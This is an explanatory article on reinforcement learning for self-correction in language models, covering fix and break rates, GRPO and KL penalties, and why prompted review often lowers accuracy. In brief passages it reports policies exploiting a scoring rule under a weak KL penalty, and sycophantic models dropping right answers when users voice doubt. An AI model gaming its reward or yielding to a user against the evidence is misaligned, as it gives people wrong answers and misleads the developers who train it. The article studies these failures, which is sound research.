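# Rewarding language models for fixing wrong answers without spoiling right ones

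## Two attempts, four outcomes, and how a reward trains a model

Self-correction means that a large language model revises an answer it has just given. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the preceding text. When asked to check its work, it may fix a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Several research groups have tried to make the first outcome more common and the second rarer through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses a numerical reward to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, because a program can check the answers.

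In the usual experiment, the model makes a first attempt at a question, receives a request to reconsider, and makes a second attempt, which counts as its final answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used a request that opens with "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks the model to correct any error. The wording is the same whether or not there is an error. In one example, a model they had trained had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The first attempt correctly reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. The second attempt first reduced the 8 to 1, which left 4 × 6 = 24, and got the right answer, 3.

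### The four outcomes

Each of the two attempts is either right or wrong, so every problem falls into one of four cells. The table shows these cells for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, before any training in self-correction. Kumar and colleagues tested the model on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The counts, and the two cells where correctness didn't change, are calculated from their figures.

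| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First attempt right** | stays right: 184 problems (36.8%) | right-to-wrong change, a break: 79 (15.8%) |
| **First attempt wrong** | wrong-to-right change, a fix: 23 (4.6%) | stays wrong: 214 (42.8%) |

Problems that stay right or stay wrong leave the score where it was. Each fix adds one correct answer and each break removes one, so

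second-attempt accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + share fixed − share broken.

For the untrained Gemini model, this gives 52.6% + 4.6% − 15.8% = 41.4%, so asking it to reconsider lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the equation is exact accounting, not an empirical model. It holds for any model and any prompt if the experimenter scores the same problems by the same rule both times. The equation alone does not explain why the model changed an answer.

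### Shares of all problems, and rates

The percentages in the table are shares of all 500 problems. They show how far the score moved, but they are a poor guide to what the model does with a given answer, because a model with few right answers has few to break. Two other rates measure this directly. The fix rate is the share of wrong first attempts that the model fixes, and the break rate is the share of right first attempts that it breaks. Gemini 1.5 Flash began with 263 right answers and broke 79, a break rate of 30%. It began with 237 wrong answers and fixed 23, a fix rate of 9.7%.

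Writing a for first-attempt accuracy, the identity becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate.

So a review raises accuracy only if the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by a / (1 − a). Reitich calculates that the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate when the model starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95%. For the untrained Gemini model the multiplier was only 1.1, but at its break rate it would have had to fix a third of its wrong answers to avoid losing accuracy, and it fixed far fewer. A stronger model can lose accuracy even if it spoils few right answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

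Papers use different names for these quantities. Yang and colleagues call the fix rate a "critique score" and report a "confidence level", which is one minus the break rate. Reitich writes of correction and corruption. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses recovery and harm. More confusingly, authors mix rates with shares of all problems, sometimes in one sentence. Kumar and colleagues write that their trained model fixes incorrect answers at 14.5%, against 9.5% for the base model, and that it reduces the proportion of correct answers it changes, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The 14.5% and 9.5% are fix rates (by their own table, the base model's should be 9.7%). The 15.8% and 1.4% are shares of all problems, and the corresponding break rates are 30% and 2.3%.

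The two kinds of figure can differ greatly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) lists all four outcomes as shares of all problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5% of the problems. Because it had only 11% right at first, it lost about 77% of its correct answers. Its accuracy still rose to 13.5%, because it fixed its wrong answers on another 11% of the problems. With such a low starting score, many of the right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and guessing again would lose most of them.

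The same net change in accuracy can come from many fixes and breaks or from almost none. In the results of Yang and colleagues, Llama3-70B moved from 76.3% to 76.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Their rates imply that it fixed about 11.7% of the questions and broke about 11.7%, almost a quarter in total. Mistral-7B stayed at 59.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with just under 1% fixed and just under 1% broken. Zhang found no fixes or breaks at all for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, where it had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after. Part of that stability came from the procedure rather than the model, because the second step asked for a decision to keep or change the answer, and in 432 cases the procedure kept it by default.

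When a publication gives only the accuracies before and after review, readers can't tell exactly how many answers were fixed and how many were broken. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, an influential negative result from 2023, reports that GPT-4 had 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right at first and 183 after one round of review. Reitich calculates that these totals are consistent with 0 to 9 fixes and 8 to 17 breaks, so the fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

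The same accounting extends to repeated review. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives each question a constant chance of a fix and of a break in every round, and derives the level at which accuracy settles:

fix rate / (fix rate + break rate).

This is also the accuracy that a single review leaves unchanged. Accuracy falls with each round if it starts above this point and rises if it starts below. For the untrained Gemini model, the formula gives about 24%, which is only a rough estimate because the calculation treats all problems as alike and the rates as fixed.

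### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute them.

On a task with checkable answers, the model first samples several answers to a question. An answer checker then scores them: it compares each one with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the score to expect on that question. It then nudges the parameters so that answers above the baseline become more probable and answers below it less. In symbols, an answer y to a question x, with reward r, moves the parameters in the direction

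(r − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y, and ∇ stands for the change of parameters that raises its logarithm fastest. Methods of this family go by the name of policy gradients. Kumar and colleagues used one of the simplest, REINFORCE. Such a method needs no worked solutions to imitate, only a score. The baseline leaves the average direction of the updates as it was but makes them less noisy.

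Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long a standard choice, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, dispenses with the critic and compares each answer with others to the same question. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the formula for what an answer earns, its advantage:

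advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the formula gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO thus gives the most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. When all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update.

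Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The algorithm maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the policy puts weight on text that was improbable under the starting model. The factor β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. If the penalty is too weak, the policy may learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of getting better at the task. Rewards from a checker are less open to this than rewards from a model of human preferences, though Mroueh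 cites a case where it happened with checkable formatting rules and a weak penalty.

Mroueh also works out what GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards converges to in an idealised setting. For each question, training scales up the starting probability of every correct answer by one factor and scales down that of every incorrect answer by another, so the chance of success rises. But an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so this kind of training amplifies what the model already does some of the time. This limits training for revision, because the untrained Gemini model turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 23 of 500 problems, which leaves few such changes to strengthen.

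With two attempts, the designer has to choose what to score. If the reward is 1 for a correct second attempt and 0 otherwise, the model gets 1 for either fixing a wrong answer or keeping a right one, and 0 for either spoiling a right answer or keeping a wrong one. A reward for the change itself has to depend on both attempts. SCoRe, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a bonus for improvement between them. Whatever the reward, the checker is present only during training. In use, the model has only the question, its own first attempt and the request for a second.

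### What the model learns between the attempts

That last condition holds in only one of three settings that discussions of self-correction often confuse. In review without feedback, the model gets no outside evidence about whether its first attempt was correct. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for this setting, to distinguish it from experiments in which the reference answer guides the revision. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class such experiments as unrealistic because nobody has the reference answer in actual use. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. Its score rose to 195 when the reference answers were used to select which answers it revised, but fell to 183 when it reviewed its work without feedback. Reitich notes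 that the gain must consist of exactly four fixes and no breaks, because the selection left every right answer unchanged.

Revising an answer after an error report is a different task from reviewing it without one. A program can supply such a report, for example a failed test or an error message from a code interpreter, both in training and in use. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested the same models under both conditions on four-option mathematics questions. GPT-4o scored 80.1% at first and 79.1% after plain review. When the experimenters told it whether each answer was correct, without revealing the solution, it reached 86.5%. Much of the benefit, especially for the weaker models, came from no longer changing right answers. The five models kept between 97% and 99.9% of them. Knowing that an answer was wrong seemed to give the models little help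 in finding the right one. GPT-4o fixed 33.4% of its wrong answers, about what it would have achieved by guessing blindly among the three remaining options, and two other models fixed only about 17%.

In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), the user replies to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", so the objection carries no more information than a neutral request to review. In ordinary use an objection may carry some information, because people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, but it also puts pressure on the model to agree with its user. The identity applies here unchanged. Qwen3-4B, a small open model given room for a full reply, started at 66% accuracy on MMLU. Under this challenge it fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers and broke 13.6% of its right ones, for a gain of 5.7 percentage points.

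## Why asking a model to review its answer can make it worse

Several groups reported in 2023 that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated some of that work in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, without giving the models any hint about which answers were wrong. In these first careful tests of review without feedback, accuracy fell in almost every case, and none showed gains like Qwen3-4B's.

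### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA. CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, and the other models answered random samples of 200 questions from each. The HotpotQA set had only 100 questions.

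After the first attempt, each round of review used two more prompts. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then a request to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 received a milder instruction to assume that the answer could be correct or incorrect and to report any serious problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

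| Model and questions | First attempt | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
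| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these losses are small. Each question in a sample of 200 counts for half a percentage point, so GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score was seven questions below its original score after the first review and three below it after the second. But GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA after one round, and Llama 2 lost over 40% of its accuracy on both datasets after two.

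After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K questions. On the rest, it broke slightly more answers than it fixed, so accuracy fell by 1.2 points. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there tend to sound relevant to the question, so a model looking for problems easily finds another plausible answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept more of their first answers than the other two models did.

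Two of the earlier studies that found gains, by Geunwoo Kim and colleagues and by Noah Shinn and colleagues, used the reference answer to decide when to stop. The procedure ended as soon as the model's answer was right, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also got gains under this rule, with GPT-3.5 rising from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Little of that gain requires skill at correction, because a program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the others would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, raising the score to about 88%.

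Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In the Self-Refine method, a model criticises and rewrites its own output. One of the method's test tasks is to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With those prompts, review raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

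Kamoi and colleagues found one of these two flaws in many positive reports. Their survey, which covers work up to May 2024, concludes that no major study had shown under fair conditions that a model could improve its answers on general tasks through its own prompted feedback. They allow exceptions for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the model only has to calculate the result of its proposed combination.

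### When a review pays

For given fix and break rates, a review raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below the break-even level, which is fix rate / (fix rate + break rate). For the untrained Gemini model, that level was about 24%, but its initial accuracy was 52.6%.

Both rates depend on whether the model rejects its first answer and what it replaces it with. The model fixes a wrong answer by rejecting it and finding the right one, but it can break a right answer by replacing it with anything else. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides fixing further into detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the first wrong step, and producing a corrected solution.

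Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and on review it rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. If it fixes 4 of the 8 but spoils 5 or more of the 18, its accuracy falls. So a model that judges answers fairly well can still make them worse overall, because most of the answers it reviews are already right.

Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, fit this account. Across five models without extended reasoning, review made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1%. The loss was smaller on harder questions, where the models had fewer right answers to spoil and more errors to fix.

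### When a user expresses doubt

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what happens when a user's doubt prompts a second attempt. In their FlipFlop experiment, a program playing the user gave the model a classification task, such as spotting a logical fallacy or answering a legal question, then replied with one of five challenges, whether or not the answer was right. If the model's response was unclear, the program asked for a final answer. The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models and seven tasks, leaving out model-task pairs where first attempts were barely better than chance.

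All ten models lost accuracy. On average, they changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points. Claude 1.3 changed 60% of its right answers and lost 35 points, while GPT-4 changed 10% of its right answers and lost 6 points. The wording of the challenge mattered a lot.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
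| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| Disagreement from a user who claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| A teacher said the answer is wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

The figures for right answers are break rates. The figures for wrong answers can be higher than the fix rates, because they can include swaps from one wrong answer to another on questions with several options. Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't random, but the difference was too small to make up for the number of right answers that could be broken.

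A neutral request to review asks the model to go back over its solution, while "Are you sure?" can be fully answered with "yes". Laban and colleagues chose all their challenges so that "yes" would confirm the first answer. The question also suggests that the user has doubts, since people seldom ask it about an answer they accept. The models in Laban's experiment did little reworking. Their replies to the challenge had a median length of 36 words, under a limit of 200 tokens, while Qwen3-4B, which gained accuracy under a similar objection in Lee's experiment, had room for a full reply. None of Laban's five challenges contains an argument, so the models had nothing new to assess.

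### Possible causes

**An instruction to find problems implies that there are some.** *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argues that this accounts for much of the harm. In one example, the question was where to find a snake in tall grass, and the model correctly chose a field. When told to find problems, it responded that snakes also live in other places and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, it kept the field.

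They compared three sets of review prompts on six collections of questions, all at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token. The first set used the "find problems" wording of Huang and colleagues. The second asked the model to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect". Average accuracy in per cent was as follows.

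| Model | First attempt | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

For three of the four models, whether review did serious harm depended on the wording of the instruction. The evidence that review helps when the wording is less harmful is weaker. Liu and colleagues report statistically significant average gains, but these are around one point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained one question out of 1,221 and GPT-4-Turbo gained six. The Qwen2.5 models gained more, up to 14 points on GSM8K for the 14-billion-parameter version. But that version started at 74.5%, more than ten points below the 3-billion-parameter version, and it rose to 86.2% even when instructed to find problems. Its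 first attempts probably had a flaw, perhaps in their format, that almost any second attempt would have fixed.

Huang and colleagues had also tried other wordings at temperature zero. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo lost one question in 200 on GSM8K and five on CommonSenseQA. With the same prompt, Llama 2 fell from 64.0% to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA, so gentler wording protects some models but not others. Liu and colleagues also class the prompts used by Kumar and colleagues as biased. The untrained Gemini model's 30% break rate is therefore partly a result of telling it "There might be an error in the solution above".

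**Models often can't tell which of their answers are wrong.** In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to judge their own solutions before any further training. Their figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B approved 93% of its right answers on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but also 72% of its wrong ones. In the *MatSciBench* runs, 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong began with the model finding a fault that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it in 56.1% of cases and switched to another wrong answer in 28.1%.

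Models seem to be worse at judging their own work than the work of others. In *RiddleBench* (2025), a set of reasoning puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flawed reasoning as flawed in 44.1% of trials when it came from another model, but in only 17.3% when it was its own. The two sets of flaws were different, and its own may have been harder to spot. An experiment by Tsui, which Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) describe in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, avoids this problem by using identical errors. Fourteen open models often corrected an error when it came from someone else but left the same error in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so part of the problem may be that models can correct their own errors but don't use that ability.

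Kamoi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the literature: models can usually revise well when they have reliable feedback, but they lack the ability to produce it. The feedback also has to do more than say whether the answer is wrong. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was told that its answer was wrong and still did about as well as if it had guessed at random among the remaining options.

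Huang and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a good prompt already draws out the model's best answer, so an extra prompt with no new information about the question can only pull the model away from it. But if the second attempt only added randomness, accuracy would not fall on average. Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at a question, each with probability p of being correct. The chance of a fix (wrong, then right) is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of a break (right, then wrong) is p × (1 − p), which is the same. Averaged over all questions, fixes and breaks would cancel. The untrained Gemini model made 79 breaks and 23 fixes, so something must have made its second attempts worse than its first.

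Randomness can do harm through the verdict, however. If the model would approve an answer with probability α at temperature 1, then at temperature T it approves it with probability

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)).

A model that rejects a right answer 20% of the time at temperature 1 would reject it about 6% of the time at temperature 0.5 and never at zero. Random rejections hit wrong answers too, but those changes help only if the new answer is right, while every change to a right answer loses a point. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse after review as the temperature rose, even when they held its first attempts fixed. GPT-4 was hardly affected. They attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to reason before giving a verdict, which was nearly settled by that point, whereas GPT-3.5 gave its verdict first. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama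 2 lost accuracy after review at temperature zero in experiments by Huang and colleagues.

Extra attempts can help if the model's most common answer is chosen, instead of each new answer replacing the last. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of majority vote with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K questions. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, the debate was right 83.2% of the time and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the debate was right 83.0% of the time and the vote 88.2%. This experiment tested debate, not one model reviewing itself, so any comparison with self-review is rough. One round of self-review takes three calls to the model and left a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 at 75.1%, while a vote among three answers reached 82.5%.

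Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, tested review and voting on the same tasks, though without matching the compute each used. On addition in base 9, with three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% at first, 24.3% after reviewing its answers and 61.5% with voting. On questions about family relationships, the figures were 45.7%, 21.8% and 52.0%. A review can discard the first answer because of a single mistaken criticism, while voting still counts that answer as one vote among several.

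**Training favours agreement.** Developers train many chat models on human ratings, and raters may reward a model for agreeing with them. The model may then learn to fit its answers to the user's apparent view at the expense of accuracy, a habit researchers call sycophancy. The FlipFlop results partly fit this explanation, since open disagreement did nearly three times as much damage as "Are you sure?". But citing a PhD or a teacher had no more effect than a bare "I don't think so".

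Laban and colleagues also found the effect both in models trained with human ratings and in models trained without them, which suggests that such ratings are not the only cause. Training Mistral 7B on artificial conversations of this kind reduced the accuracy loss by 60%. This shows that training can reduce the habit, but not that earlier training created it. Agreement with the user is also a poor explanation for the harm from neutral requests, because they give the model no opinion to agree with.

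### Newer measurements

Before training their models with separate rewards for judging and revising, Han and colleagues measured how Self-Refine prompting alone affected accuracy. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.6% to 68.4%, Qwen2.5-3B from 66.6% to 65.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 42.8% to 13.4%. On average across eight tests, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 16.1, while Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.2.

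Much of Llama's loss probably came from formatting failures, where the checker found no readable answer. Han and colleagues don't count these cases, but other results from the same model suggest they were common. On ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, Llama fell from 57.1% to 8.8%. A model that abandoned every first answer and guessed among the other three options would still score about 14%. Llama's judgements of its own answers also seem too accurate to explain its 29-point drop on MATH500, since they imply that it rejected right answers on only about 7% of the problems. This is only a rough check, because the judging prompt may have differed from the Self-Refine one. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives about 5% of problems against a loss of 7 points, so changing right answers to wrong ones could account for most of its decline.

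These are small models from 2024 that answer without long reasoning. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the evidence is mixed and does not settle whether a bare request to review still lowers accuracy. Much of it concerns checking that the model does unprompted, before it gives an answer. In a pilot study, Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs as they solved MATH500 problems. They used GPT-4.1 to extract each successive answer from the reasoning. Over 90% of revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong, and only a small fraction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

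That is evidence of wasted effort more than of harm. It may also overstate the waste, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to record every restatement of an answer separately, so a confirmation could count as a revision that changed nothing.

A reasoning model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to whether it has recovered from an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of R1 models on GSM8K questions. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they left it in the text and still gave the right final answer.

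Some recent results are positive. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, reports that DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated rounds of refinement, with diminishing returns in longer chains. Some of the methods it covers use evidence from the web, so its overall conclusion covers more than review without feedback.

*LUCID* (2026) reports a second positive result, on the task of grading single steps of reasoning as sound or unsound. One round of prompted self-correction raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% on 1,000 steps, and a separate run on 5,000 steps gave a gain of 6.2 points. The researchers also had a labelled diagnostic set, and if they used it to shape the review prompt, the model had some outside help. In the 1,000-step run, almost all of the gain came from grading fewer sound steps as unsound. These mistakes fell from 144 to 76, while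 the total number of correct grades rose by 67. Most of the steps were sound, so a first verdict of "unsound" was probably wrong more often than right, and reconsidering it was likely to help.

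## How training produces a model that never revises

If a model spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones when reviewing its work, training can prevent the drop in accuracy by teaching the model which answers to change, or by teaching it to change none. Changing none is much easier to learn, and several research groups have accidentally trained models to do it. After this never-revising collapse, a model asked to review its answer repeats its first attempt, whether or not that attempt was right.

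### Signs of collapse

A good reviewer and a collapsed model both have a low break rate, because both leave right answers alone. The collapsed model also keeps its wrong answers, so its fix rate is near zero. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept 97.7% of its right answers and still fixed 14.5% of its wrong ones, so its stability was justified.

Researchers also measure how often the final answer changes and how much of the text changes. For the text, Kumar and colleagues use an edit distance ratio, which is the edit distance between the two attempts (roughly, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other) divided by their combined length. A ratio of zero means the second attempt is a verbatim copy of the first. The two measures can disagree because a model can reword a solution and keep its answer. *PAG* (2025), which proposes a training method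 for self-correction, describes this form of collapse, in which later attempts repeat the first with superficial changes.

All these measurements should be compared with the same model's results before training, because some models, like Mistral-7B on MMLU, rarely fix or break an answer even without training in revision.

In this literature, "collapse" can also mean that training itself breaks down. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened in small models under a strict KL penalty on the first attempt, which SCoRe uses in its first stage. The divergence from the starting model exploded and the reward fell to zero, whereas a model that never revises can still earn a good reward.

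### Imitating successful revisions

The obvious way to teach a model to revise is to show it examples. Supervised fine-tuning does this by raising the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions, both using examples built from Gemini 1.5 Flash's own attempts at MATH problems.

For the version based on STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from 2022), the researchers had the model answer many problems and review its answers. They kept only the conversations in which a wrong first attempt led to a right second one, fine-tuned the model on those, and ran this cycle three times. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong responses with right ones, as if the model had revised the first into the second, then fine-tuned once. They also trained a variant of each with extra examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave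 right answers alone.

The table gives the results on 500 test problems as percentages of all 500. The figures for answers that stayed right or stayed wrong are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Stays right | Fixed | Broken | Stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
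| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 43.8 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 48.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 42.2 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 45.0 |

Plain STaR raised the model's fix rate from 9.7% to 12.1%, but it also raised the break rate from 30% to 35%. Every training example started with a wrong answer and changed it, so none could teach the model when to keep an answer. Adding examples that start and end with a right answer cut the break rate to 4.1%, but also cut the fix rate by about half, to 5.6%. The net gain from review was two problems out of 500.

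Pair-SFT did better, fixing 11.3% of its wrong answers and breaking 6.9% of its right ones, for a net gain of nine problems. Kumar and colleagues point out that nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model came from fewer breaks. Adding the right-to-right examples then made the model stop revising altogether. After review, the same 275 answers were right and the same 225 were wrong.

A likely reason is that the request for review is the same in both kinds of example, so a model that can't detect its own errors can't tell whether an example calls for a new answer or the old one. Copying the old answer is always correct in a right-to-right example, and it is easy to learn because the old answer is already in the input. Kumar and colleagues say only that the added data biases the model too strongly against changing its answer.

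The collapsed model also had the highest second-attempt accuracy in the table, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen it. It beat plain Pair-SFT by four problems, entirely because its first attempts were better.

The trained models' revised solutions show the same caution. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, but the STaR model trained with right-to-right examples often made no edits. The Pair-SFT model made some edits but was still conservative.

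Fine-tuning can make a model repeat its first answer even when the training examples contain no revision. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python code that reproduces a chart from an image. The model then sees the picture its code produced, or an error message if the code failed, and writes a second version. This gives the model feedback, but when the code works, it still has to find any discrepancies itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its code in 10.9% of second attempts before fine-tuning, and in 81.5% after fine-tuning on 160,000 pairs of charts and code, each with only one attempt.

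Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 7,000 two-attempt examples from a much larger model, chosen because the second attempt scored clearly higher. Repetition dropped to 2.3%. But on charts that rendered both times, the second version scored an average of 0.54 points lower than the first on a 100-point scale. The model had learned to rewrite its code but not to improve it, so a low repetition rate is not evidence of useful revision either.

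### Learning to fix someone else's mistakes

Imitation has a separate weakness called distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's errors, but fine-tuning may change the kinds of errors the model makes. It may therefore learn to correct mistakes it no longer makes.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by tracking the share of problems that the Pair-SFT model fixed during training. The share rose when the model revised stored first attempts from the original model, strongly on the training problems and slightly on new ones. It fell when the model revised its own current first attempts on new problems.

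Their programming results were similar. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and gave it faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Pair-SFT raised the share it repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%. But the same fine-tuning made the model worse at revising its own programs on HumanEval, another programming test. Before fine-tuning, it fixed 7.9% of the problems and broke 4.9%. Afterward, it fixed 4.3% and broke 6.1%.

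Distribution shift explains only part of that contrast. All of PaLM 2's programs were faulty, so the model didn't have to decide whether to change them and had no correct programs to spoil. The repair test also used exercises of the kind it had trained on. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each share above represents between 7 and 13 programs.

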